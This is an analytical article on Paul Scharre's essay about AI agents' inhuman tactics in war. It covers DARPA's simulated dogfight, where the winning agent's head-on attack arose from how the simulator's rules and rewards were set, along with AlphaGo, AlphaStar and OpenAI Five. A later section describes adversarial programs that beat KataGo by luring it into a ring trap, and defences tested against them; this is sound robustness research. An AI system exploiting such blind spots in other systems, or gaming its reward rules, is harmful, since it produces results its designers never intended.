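# Paul Scharre's "AI's Inhuman Advantage": Machine Tactics in War

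## What the essay argues

Paul Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* is an essay on how artificial intelligence may change the way armed forces fight. War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about defence, published it on 10 April 2023. The essay discusses AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it, such as flying an aircraft or playing a game. Scharre argues that the best agents of the preceding years outperformed people and also fought in ways that people do not. He expects the armed forces that understand this difference to gain a large advantage.

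Scharre opens with a simulated dogfight contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held for AI pilots. The winning agent beat an experienced fighter pilot 15–0. It fired while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other, a shot that pilots are forbidden to take in training because they might collide. The agent learned this tactic through practice, without anyone programming it.

Scharre is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. According to his CNAS biography, he served in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger and then worked at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons. He adapted the essay from his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), about AI and national power. He also wrote *Army of None* (2018), about autonomous weapons.

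### How an agent learns to play

Most of the agents in the essay learned by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The agent acts, the situation changes, and a formula called the reward function scores the result. Over many attempts, the agent learns to choose actions that earn more reward. Nobody shows it the correct move, whereas in the more familiar kind of machine learning, a program studies examples that people have labelled with the right answer.

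Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the whole process. Let the reward function give 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. The program keeps a table with one number for every position on the board, its running estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions stand at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all the others start at 0.5, which is only a guess. On most turns the program moves to whichever available position has the highest number. Occasionally it moves at random, since otherwise it would never visit positions that it had underrated early on. After each ordinary move it revises the number of the position it came from, V(S), in the light of the position it reached, V(S′):

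V(S) ← V(S) + α [V(S′) − V(S)]

The fraction α determines how fast the program learns. If α is 0.1 and a position rated 0.5 leads directly to a win, its rating rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.55. In later games, the position one move earlier also rises a little because it now leads to a position rated 0.55, and the increases gradually spread back to the opening moves. Against a short-sighted opponent, the program learns to set traps several moves deep without being told what a trap is.

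Larger games have too many possibilities to store in a table. Scharre puts the number of possible actions at any moment in StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game, at about 10²⁶. Agents for games of this size use a neural network instead, which lets them apply what they learn in one position to similar positions they have never seen.

The program also needs an opponent, and the easiest one to supply is itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as training in which agents interact with copies or past versions of themselves. If the noughts-and-crosses program plays both sides, each improvement on one side gives the other a harder game, and no human player is needed. A known flaw of the method is that an agent that plays only its latest self can get by on a few tricks that work against that opponent, and can lose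 the ability to beat any other. For that reason OpenAI Five, the team of agents that OpenAI trained for the fantasy battle game Dota 2, played a fifth of its games against its own past versions, as the company explains in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further refinement, which is to draw opponents from a pool of past versions and favour the more challenging ones.

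This procedure doesn't refer to how people play. The reward function scores only results, so it makes no difference whether a master would admire a move or call it absurd. People learn standard openings from teachers, risk death if they fly head-on at another aircraft in training, and can manage only so much at once with their hands and eyes. An agent in a simulator faces none of these constraints unless its designers build them in. The choice of reward function also affects an agent's style. Scharre notes that AlphaGo, the go program of the AI company DeepMind, maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so once it is ahead it plays safe and settles for a narrow win.

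DeepMind later trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable for some problems. Within 24 hours of training, the new program was beating a version that had learned from human players. The researchers thought it might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play" (quoted in Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). Self-play does not guarantee unusual strategies, because trial and error may lead an agent to the same moves as people where people already play well.

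### From games to war

Scharre's argument has four steps:

1. In go, chess, poker, computer strategy games and a simulated dogfight, AI agents play in ways that skilled people do not.
2. The differences recur from game to game: more speed and precision, attention to the whole field at once, closer coordination, better-judged risks and a wider range of strategies.
3. These qualities are valuable in war.
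4. Armed forces that learn to use them will therefore gain a large advantage.

Scharre supports his argument with many small observations of AI systems playing games. OpenAI Five countered attacks faster than human players could react, even with a 200-millisecond delay that its developers had added to match human reflexes. It also judged more precisely than people do when a badly wounded character should still attack. The poker program Libratus varied its bets more widely than any professional, sometimes betting twenty times the pot.

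Some parts of the pattern are better supported than others. To illustrate speed, Scharre compares the 15 to 20 moves that a chess grandmaster can look ahead with the 60,000 positions that the program AlphaZero examines each second. The first figure is a depth and the second is a rate, so the comparison shows less than it seems to. He lists aggressiveness among the agents' strengths, but later finds that agents in general are neither more aggressive nor more cautious than people, only better at judging which the situation requires. He also counts long-term planning as a strength in chess, go and poker but a weakness in StarCraft II and Dota 2.

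Scharre connects games to war through command and control, the work of gathering information, making decisions and directing forces. Both sides in a computer strategy game have the same units and access to the same information, so he reasons that when AI agents win, they must be processing information, choosing and acting better than people do. He notes that a general's staff does that kind of work too. He grants that the games are vastly simpler than the real world, but his argument still relies heavily on this comparison. An agent coordinates well in Dota 2 because it has practised that game at enormous length, not because it has a general gift for coordination, as an officer might. Whether a combat agent could do the same depends on whether anyone can build a realistic enough environment for it to practise in. All of the essay's evidence comes from games and simulation, none from a battlefield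 or a live exercise.

Scharre concludes that by training algorithms for command and control, militaries "could potentially render their competitors demoralized and helpless", as AI agents have done to human players in computer games.

### Better execution and new ideas

"Fighting differently" covers two claims here. One is that machines carry out known tactics better than people can, and the other is that they find tactics people had not considered. Scharre moves between the two without much warning.

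The head-on gun attack is mostly a matter of execution. Pilots knew of the shot, and their training rules forbade it, but they lacked the split-second aim to make it worthwhile. AlphaGo's most famous move against the champion Lee Sedol was a discovery. Any beginner could have put the stone there, but by the program's own estimate only 1 human player in 10,000 would have done so. Execution and discovery sometimes overlap. Scharre remarks that superhuman precision opens up strategies unavailable to people. Few people will study a tactic that nobody can perform, so such strategies are likely to go unexplored.

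It matters which claim is true because some of the resulting advantages would last longer in a war than others. Opponents can copy an idea. Chess grandmasters explored new openings after AlphaZero, and the StarCraft professional Dario Wünsch said that DeepMind's agent AlphaStar had shown him strategies he had not thought of. People on both sides may therefore soon use a tactic that a machine invented. Superhuman aim stays with whoever owns the machine, but that advantage holds only if real sensors and guns perform about as well as simulated ones.

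Scharre suspects that agents in StarCraft II and Dota 2 relied on their small-unit skills at the expense of planning. Agents often settle on a mediocre strategy when it is easy to find. Because a win earns the same reward however it is achieved, an agent that is fast enough to win with familiar strategies may never develop new ones.

Scharre himself comes closest to distinguishing speed and precision from strategy near the end, when he discusses how people feel about these abilities. Game players tend to regard superhuman speed and precision as unfair and to celebrate brilliant strategy. He expects commanders to feel the reverse, welcoming quick reflexes because they can see the benefit and hesitating over a plan they cannot understand.

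### Limits and recommendations

Scharre states two limits on his argument. First, the specific algorithms and tactics that win at chess, go, poker, StarCraft II or Dota 2 would not transfer to combat; he expects only the broad qualities to carry over. Second, agents are brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those in training. OpenAI's engineers had to rework their Dota 2 agents whenever the developers updated the game. Scharre thinks such weaknesses could be fatal in combat, where there are no rules. Self-play adds to this concern because an agent trained only against versions of itself has prepared for a rather narrow set of enemies.

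Scharre expanded on this point in a later interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, which covers AI and other global risks. He said that peacetime planners should expect their systems to do worse in war than in tests, because they can't collect good data by testing against the real enemy, as a military already at war can, for example in Ukraine. He added that people who see a machine do one task well tend to trust it with a similar task, where it may fail badly.

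The essay argues that the US military should invest more in prototyping, experimentation and wargaming with AI systems. If an AI agent's strengths and weaknesses are unlike a soldier's, officers cannot learn them from experience with soldiers and have to try the systems out. Scharre gives no budget and does not say which functions to try first. He also emphasised use over ownership in the interview, where he said that in past military revolutions the side that worked out what to do with the tank or the aeroplane gained more than the side that had it first. Three years after the essay, Scharre (2026) still saw the main obstacles as slow bureaucracies, slow procurement and military cultures that resist uncomfortable change, and dismissed the idea that ethical hand-wringing was to blame.

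Scharre also objects to describing an AI system as a teammate or a copilot, as American defence projects sometimes do. He considers this misleading because the system processes information in a way that is alien to people, and a commander who pictures a colleague will expect a colleague's judgement and mistakes. He does not object to people and machines working together. A 2023 review from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, quotes the conclusion of his book *Four Battlegrounds* that the most effective militaries will "find ways to optimally employ human-machine teaming". In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in which players must cooperate, agents have to learn from human data because those that learn through self-play alone behave too differently from people. Training an agent to work well with people may therefore remove some of the strangeness that made it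 valuable, a tension Scharre touches on but does not resolve.

Scharre treats opacity, the difficulty of seeing why an agent does what it does, mainly as an obstacle to trust, because leaders may have to decide whether to follow advice they do not fully understand. The essay's largest gap is that he says almost nothing about what happens if they follow it and the fighting then moves too fast for them to control. He has raised such concerns elsewhere. A TIME profile quoted him on the pace of AI progress: "I don't know why more people aren't worried." In *Four Battlegrounds*, he described how armies might cede one decision after another to machines until people could no longer control escalation or end a war when they chose, though he thought this unlikely in the near or even the medium term. He also told 80,000 Hours about a possible "flash war", similar to the sudden crashes that trading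 algorithms have caused in financial markets. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices swing too far, and Scharre would like militaries to build comparable limits into their autonomous systems, so that a person has to act before things go further. He concedes, however, that there is no good way to call a timeout in a war.

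## How an AI pilot learned to attack head-on

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Scharre's essay opens with the finale of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams, ranging from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm, spent less than a year building agents to fly a simulated F-16, an American fighter jet. The agents fought one against one at close range, with guns and no missiles. Before moving on to real aircraft, DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn this kind of fighting. It also wanted to know whether pilots would come to trust the software.

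The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and ran the events. It broadcast the final online from 18 to 20 August 2020 and describes it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, entered an agent called Falco, which beat Lockheed's agent by 16 kills to 4 in the last round. Falco then faced a human pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, he had graduated from the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course and had flown the aircraft for more than 2,000 hours. He wore a virtual-reality headset and used replica controls.

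Falco won all five fights, so the official score was 5–0. Scharre's figure of 15–0 is probably a count of gun attacks rather than fights. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a US Navy officer counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco over the five fights and none by Banger.

The first four fights were short. Falco turned straight towards Banger and fired as the two aircraft closed nose to nose. "The kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said before the last fight, according to Verdict. In that fight he turned away hard and descended to the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had often crashed. He lasted longer than before but still lost.

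### The simulated gun

The simulator's gun had no bullets and no trigger. An aircraft did damage automatically whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, give the exact rule. The opponent had to be between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within 1 degree of the direction in which the nose pointed. At a distance of d feet, it lost health at this rate per second:

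D(d) = (3000 − d) / 2500

The damage rate is zero at 3,000 feet and rises steadily to 1 unit per second at 500 feet. The gun does no damage at closer range. The cone narrows from about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet to about 17 feet at 500 feet, so the shot is hardest to hold where it does the most damage.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 500 miles per hour each. The distance between them shrinks by 1,467 feet per second, so they cross the gun's 2,500-foot range in about 1.7 seconds. An aircraft that aims perfectly throughout does an average of 0.5 units of damage per second, or about 0.85 units in total. If an undamaged aircraft has 1 unit of health, one such pass nearly destroys it. A slower pass does more damage because it lasts longer, and a single perfect pass is fatal if the closing speed is below 1,250 feet per second.

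An aircraft that holds its aim for only half of the 1.7 seconds does half the damage if its lapses are spread evenly, but steady aim does three times as much damage in the near half of the pass as in the far half. The table compares several cases at the same closing speed.

| When the aim is on target | Seconds on target | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pass, 3,000 to 500 feet | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| Half the time, spread evenly | 0.85 | 0.43 |
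| Far half only, 3,000 to 1,750 feet | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Near half only, 1,750 to 500 feet | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Until 1,000 feet, then breaks off | 1.36 | 0.55 |
| Until 800 feet, then breaks off | 1.50 | 0.66 |

If one aircraft aims perfectly and the other is on target half the time, the first does 0.85 units of damage and takes 0.43. It ends the pass with more than half its health, and its opponent is almost out of health. Ben Bell, who led Falco's development, described the fights against Lockheed similarly. Both aircraft pointed at each other and did damage, but Falco gained its lead in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim slipped outside the cone.

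*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a much deadlier gun than DARPA's simulator did. An aircraft in the firing zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed every hundredth of a second, so it is almost certain to be destroyed within 0.03 seconds. In DARPA's simulator, it could lose at most 0.03 units of health in that time. An agent trained under the 2025 rule therefore has good reason to shoot first but little reason to practise holding its aim.

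### How Falco came to attack head-on

Heron trained Falco entirely by reinforcement learning. Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, explained the method in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview*. The reward function was simple, based mainly on how closely the aircraft's nose pointed at the target and its distance from the target. It included no instruction to shoot on the first pass.

The opponents came from league training, in which an agent practises against a varied pool of other agents and the developers keep the most successful. Heron modelled its league on DeepMind's league for AlphaStar. Heron's eventually contained 102 agents, which differed in their reward functions, their neural networks and the way they controlled the aircraft.

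At first the agents could barely fly. As they improved, they learned the standard manoeuvres for getting behind an opponent and how to defend against them. It became hard for either side to get a steady shot, and many fights ended in draws. Darcey believes that the agents with the highest win rates were those that instead shot head-on at the start and then tried to set up the same shot again. Heron kept those agents. This is the developers' interpretation after the event, but it fits the way a league works. If the league ranks agents by the share of fights they win, an agent with 60 wins and 40 deaths ranks above one with 10 wins and 90 draws, even though a pilot would much rather have the second record.

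Heron's attitude to risk also encouraged head-on attacks. Bell told Sandboxx News, in *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, that Falco gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and avoiding damage itself. If it estimated a 51% chance of a kill as the aircraft approached each other on equal terms, it would attack. If a kill is worth 1 and a death −1, the expected value of attacking is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so a program that maximises its score should do it. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 deaths for Falco in its fights with other agents. That is an excellent contest record, but a pilot with the same odds would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving ten such fights.

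The tactic also depended on very steady flying, which Heron had worked on first. Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while most of its competitors seemed to adjust theirs about 50 times. Bell told Aviation Today (2020) that the slower rate helped. Because the agent could not correct itself constantly, it had to choose a path that would keep the opponent in the cone for the next three seconds. Scharre puts speed first among the advantages of machines, but Falco won the tournament while apparently making fewer, better control decisions than most of its rivals.

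The published figures for Falco's training are inconsistent. Darcey accepted a figure of 4 billion steps, thought each step was a tenth of a second, and put the total at 31 years of flying, but 4 billion steps of that length come to less than 13 years. Aviation Week reported billions of dogfights, which must be far too high, since even a ten-second fight would take a hundred steps. The training took about five weeks.

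### Lockheed's agent and the choice of reward

Lockheed's agent provides better evidence of where the tactic came from, because Pope and colleagues published its reward functions. The agent has three policies, or learned rules for choosing actions, and a selector that decides ten times a second which one flies the aircraft. Two of the policies are "shooters", and the third tries to reach the control zone, an area behind the opponent from which a pursuer can counter anything the opponent does.

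These policies differ mainly in how their reward functions score position. Let θ be the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent, divided by 180 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The shooters' score for position is −θ^(4/9), which reaches its maximum of 0 when the nose points straight at the opponent. This formula leaves out the angle off the opponent's tail, so an approach from the front scores as well as one from behind. The control-zone policy uses a longer formula that includes this angle. It gives about 1 − θ when the agent is directly behind its opponent and about −1, the worst possible score, when it is directly in front, however well it is aiming.

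All three policies also gained reward for hitting the opponent and lost it for being hit, and they used the same aircraft, gun and learning algorithm. The shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on, while the control-zone policy learned to get behind the opponent. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Lockheed also started the shooters' practice fights with one aircraft already in the other's firing zone. Even so, it shows that small design changes could determine whether an agent fought like a trained pilot or flew straight at its enemy.

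The complete agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructors' course 5–0, taking aggressive shots from the front and side. Two teams using different algorithms and training schemes had therefore developed much the same tactic in the same simulator.

Lockheed's agent lost the final at close range. It scored 7% more shots than Falco but took them from farther away, where each did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off and prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept coming. In the worked example, an aircraft that breaks off at 800 feet gives up almost a quarter of its potential damage, all of which it would have done in the last fifth of a second. Pope and colleagues suspect they caused this habit by multiplying the aircraft's health by ten during part of the training, which they did to give the agents more practice in gun range. Preparing for the next pass is more useful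 when an aircraft can absorb ten times the damage. When Lockheed's agent survived the first exchange, it usually gained the advantage.

### What the simulator left out

The most serious objection to the result is that the simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the broadcast, called Falco's aim "superhuman" but pointed out that no one has such information in real combat. The weapon has a tolerance of 1 degree, so at 500 feet, an error of 9 feet in the opponent's estimated position is enough to make a perfectly flown shot miss.

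The laboratory designed Banger's display to match the information the agents received, and a symbol showed him where to look when he lost sight of Falco. But he had to take all this in by eye while flying. A pilot in a real aircraft must also judge how far ahead of a moving target to shoot, but the simulated gun did not require this.

In training, pilots must not pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot from too far round towards the front of the other aircraft. The simulator did not enforce the separation rule. Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said both aircraft in the match routinely broke these limits. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

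These rules exist to keep pilots alive. A U.S. Navy briefing guide tells pilots to break off every gun attack at 1,000 feet so that they pass at least 500 feet apart. *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a Navy manual for trainee jet pilots, adds that they should always assume the other pilot hasn't seen them. At the closing speed in the example, an aircraft that keeps firing until 500 feet has about a third of a second left to avoid a collision. Distance also protects a pilot from the wreckage of an aircraft he just shot down, a danger that remains in war.

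Pilots carry their training habits into combat. Banger said that he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit another aircraft, or taking a shot from the front, and that the AI would exploit this. Even if he had taken the head-on shot, breaking off at 1,000 feet out of habit would have meant losing more than a third of the damage he could have done. Falco had no such habit, and perhaps no reason to acquire one. Pope and colleagues describe two ways for an aircraft to lose all its health, gun damage and flying below 1,000 feet, and do not include collision.

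The simulation also left out the physical strain of flying, which probably helped Banger, who was sitting in a chair. In the last fight, he and Falco circled for a long time at 9 g, which in a real jet would press a pilot into the seat with nine times their normal weight. The Navy commander once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap.

Heron conceded much of this. Darcey agreed that Falco had a great advantage over the human pilot and said the company had always known Falco would have perfect information. In his view, the aim was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. Bell said Heron could make the agent give more weight to its own safety, but added that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot for him against a single enemy.

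### Superior skill or favourable rules

Falco's win over Lockheed is the clearest evidence of its skill. Both agents had the same aircraft, gun and perfect information, so none of these can explain the 16–4 score. Falco aimed better and pressed its attacks to closer range, although Lockheed's training error contributed to the difference in range. When opponents declined the head-on pass, Falco could also fight conventionally by getting behind them and shooting, as it eventually did to Banger. The Navy commander was impressed by how efficiently it managed its speed and altitude, a task that takes up part of a human pilot's attention throughout a fight.

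The decision to attack head-on came largely from the rules. The gun did most damage at close range, the simulator did not enforce a safe distance, and Heron's agent gave no more weight to avoiding damage than to inflicting it. Attacking head-on was sensible under those conditions, and Lockheed's shooters did it too. Javorsek warned after the match that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered.

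It is harder to say how much of the victory over Banger came from skill, because Falco's aim depended on perfect information and the trials included no match with noisy sensors. Banger also had little time to adapt, because all five fights took about ten minutes in total. Falco could not learn during a match. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) describes five later simulated fights in which a more persistent opponent, a gamer called Sungho, took advantage of this. He lost several times, adjusted his approach and became the first person to shoot Falco down. He did this only once, but Heron credited him with a human ability to learn on the spot that its agent lacked.

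Scharre is therefore right that nobody programmed Falco to attack head-on, but people did write the rules that made the attack advantageous. If a collision had counted as a loss and the agents had needed to find each other with imperfect sensors, the same training might have produced a more cautious pilot. DARPA later flew agents in a real F-16, and precise control seems more likely to carry over to a real aircraft than the head-on attack.

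## What the games showed and where the agents failed

### Move 37 and the meaning of "inhuman"

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world go titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled Lee so much that he got up and left the room. Scharre quotes odds of 1 in 10,000 for this move. That figure is an estimate from a neural network in AlphaGo, not a count of how often players chose the move. The network had learned from about 30 million expert moves to predict what a strong player would do, and it gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

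That number measures how unusual the move was. Most moves that experts almost never play are simply bad, and AlphaGo judged quality separately, by exploring possible continuations. At each step of this search it followed the move with the highest total of two parts, which in simplified form are:

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the continuations tried so far, P is the probability that a person would play the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is a constant. Before the search has tried either move, an obvious move with a P of 0.3 gets a bonus 3,000 times as large as the bonus for a move with a P of 0.0001. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome such a low probability.

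On this model, an inhuman tactic is one that has high value but that people are unlikely to use. This excludes blunders, which have low value, and good textbook moves, which people are likely to use. People may be unlikely to use a tactic because they don't think of it, as with move 37, or because they can't carry it out well enough, as with the head-on gun attack.

People occasionally play moves this unlikely too. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game. AlphaGo had been ahead, but it answered badly and lost its only game of the match. Its developers later corrected the weakness Lee had found.

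Scharre relies on expert opinion, not a measured probability, in discussing AlphaZero and Libratus. AlphaZero learned chess entirely through self-play. It gave up pieces for no immediate gain to open lines of attack on the king, and it favoured moves that left it more options later. Scharre quotes a professional who lost to Libratus on how it varied its betting. The professionals also found situations that Libratus had not worked out in advance and handled poorly, and its researchers had to fill those gaps overnight.

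### AlphaStar: strategy or control?

Dexterity played no part in AlphaGo's wins, but it matters in StarCraft II. Players distinguish "macro", managing an economy and an army, from "micro", controlling individual units in a fight. With good enough micro, a smaller army can beat a larger one.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster ones. The program averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

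The averages are misleading, as Korzekwa (2019) showed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In the game he examined most closely, MaNa's fastest bursts came early, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle. Korzekwa also studied 15 games between professionals and found no one who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat, even for five seconds. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 500 for more than five seconds six times, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, though he is not an expert player and sorted combat from other activity by eye.

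These agents also saw the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game hides from both players. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and MaNa beat it in a live rematch in January 2019. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), he scouted carefully and built a powerful army of units called Immortals to defeat its mass of Stalkers, a basic attacking unit. Irpan (2019) questioned whether massing Stalkers would work for people, since it may require superhuman control. The rematch doesn't isolate the effect of the camera, because the new agent had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa notes that agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa.

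Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a later version with tighter limits. It could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, had to use a camera and had delays in both seeing and acting. It trained for 44 days in a league of twelve learning agents and almost 900 saved opponents. Three main agents tried to beat everyone. The other nine were "exploiters", which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. When a main agent played a saved opponent, the league usually chose that opponent with a probability proportional to

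(1 − w)^p

where w is the agent's win rate against it and p controls how strongly the league favours difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It will then play the hardest of them in 71% of these games, the even match in 28% and the easiest in 1%. If the agent forgets how to beat an old opponent, that opponent soon returns.

The final agents played anonymously on the game's public server and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. TLO, by then a co-author, said their control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. The best agent was rated 6,275, slightly below TLO's rating of about 6,335. An earlier, faster version had beaten him 5–0, although he was not playing his professional race (one of the game's three factions). The comparison is rough because the later system also had to master all three races and several maps. It suggests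 that AlphaStar's strategy was good enough for the top league without superhuman speed, but not that its strategy was superhuman.

Much of that strategy came from people. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, and its later training penalised it for straying too far from human choices. When Vinyals and colleagues left out the human data in a smaller experiment, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. MaNa said after his defeat that AlphaStar had "a very human style of gameplay". Scharre leaves out this remark but quotes the next sentence of MaNa's statement, about how much MaNa relied on forcing mistakes.

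### OpenAI Five and its 99.4%

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the program's average reaction time as 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. The delay that Scharre mentions therefore brought the program close to human speed. But it received all the information available to its team at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it.

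Scharre emphasises the five agents' coordinated attacks. All five were copies of one neural network and received almost identical information, although he describes them as separate team members under different AI players. Unlike soldiers whose radios fail, the agents did not have to work out what their teammates knew or rely on messages that could be delayed or misunderstood.

After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, but in 3,140 of those wins the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Excluding those games, the win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams accounted for the 42 human victories, so at least one team beat the system more than once. Both the match and the public games used a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 playable characters and no items that let a player control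 several units at once. Hand-written scripts, not the neural network, decided the order in which the characters bought their equipment.

The system's style also became less strange with practice. Early versions relied entirely on winning large group fights and could not recover if they lost them. Later versions gathered resources when they were behind and concentrated them on their strongest characters, as human players do. They still moved characters around the map more often than human teams and used up scarce abilities sooner.

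### Why planning was uneven

Scharre praises the agents' long-term planning but suspects that they relied on small-unit tactics in StarCraft II and Dota 2. Both observations may be right, because the programs work differently. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Libratus had the exact rules of their games and could use them to calculate ahead. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five chose each action directly from a neural network, without searching through future positions, so any long-term plan had to come from training.

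OpenAI measured how far ahead that training reached. Its agents valued a reward slightly less for each step they had to wait, multiplying it by a factor γ. If each step lasts T seconds, the horizon over which rewards count is roughly

H = T / (1 − γ)

With steps of 0.133 seconds and a discount factor γ of 0.9993, the horizon H is about three minutes, while a game lasts about 45 minutes. The agents won more often when OpenAI lengthened the horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes, so they could learn to work for distant rewards, though over only part of a game.

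An experiment with AlphaStar supports Scharre's suspicion more directly. Vinyals and colleagues relaxed the limit on how fast it could act and were surprised to find that it played worse. They suggest that it may have focused more on refining its micro than on learning varied strategies.

### Brittleness

At one Dota 2 match, OpenAI let the audience choose its team's characters, and the audience chose badly. The agents kept using their usual tactics, which didn't suit the new line-up, and performed poorly. This is a clear example of brittleness, since only the team had changed and the rules were the same.

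Scharre's other example, the "surgery" that engineers performed on OpenAI Five, is more mixed. They operated more than twenty times in ten months, often to enlarge the network or let the agents see and do more. But game updates required some of the operations, and one such update arrived eight days before the match against OG. The repairs also had a drawback that became clear when OpenAI trained a fresh system from scratch on the final version of the game. The new system needed about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98% of its games against the repaired one, but training it took two months. An army whose enemy changed its equipment every few weeks would have to choose between repairing its agent quickly and training a better one that would arrive too late.

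KataGo, the strongest freely available go program, proved vulnerable to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger KataGo did not detect. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of the time.

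The attacker was a terrible go player, and amateurs beat it. Its moves were inhuman under the definition above, but they were highly effective only against KataGo and similar programs. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trap to its training, which cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%. After Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, it won 92% of its games. Next they put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of its games at a moderate search depth. Finally they replaced the type of neural network, and the ring attack worked on that too.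 They suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning has the same blind spots.

These attackers had an important advantage because they could run KataGo's network as often as they liked. An enemy would need to steal the software or capture a working drone to do the same. But the attack also worked on other go programs that it had not trained against, so secrecy might offer only partial protection. AlphaStar's exploiters provided some of this hostile practice during training, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their anonymous matches did not measure how well people could exploit it in repeated play. Korzekwa describes games on the public server in which a player that was probably AlphaStar blocked the way into its own base with buildings and kept using failing tactics.

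### Does winning at games mean better command?

Because the two sides in the computer games have equal forces, Scharre concludes from the games that machines "can dramatically outperform humans in command and control". But players are spared much of a headquarters' work, since reports are accurate, units obey instantly, and everyone knows what counts as winning.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) give the most developed version of this objection in *Prediction and Judgment*. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment about goals and values, and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, but both may be lacking in war. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, they give the example of a machine that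 forecasts rain, while a person still has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

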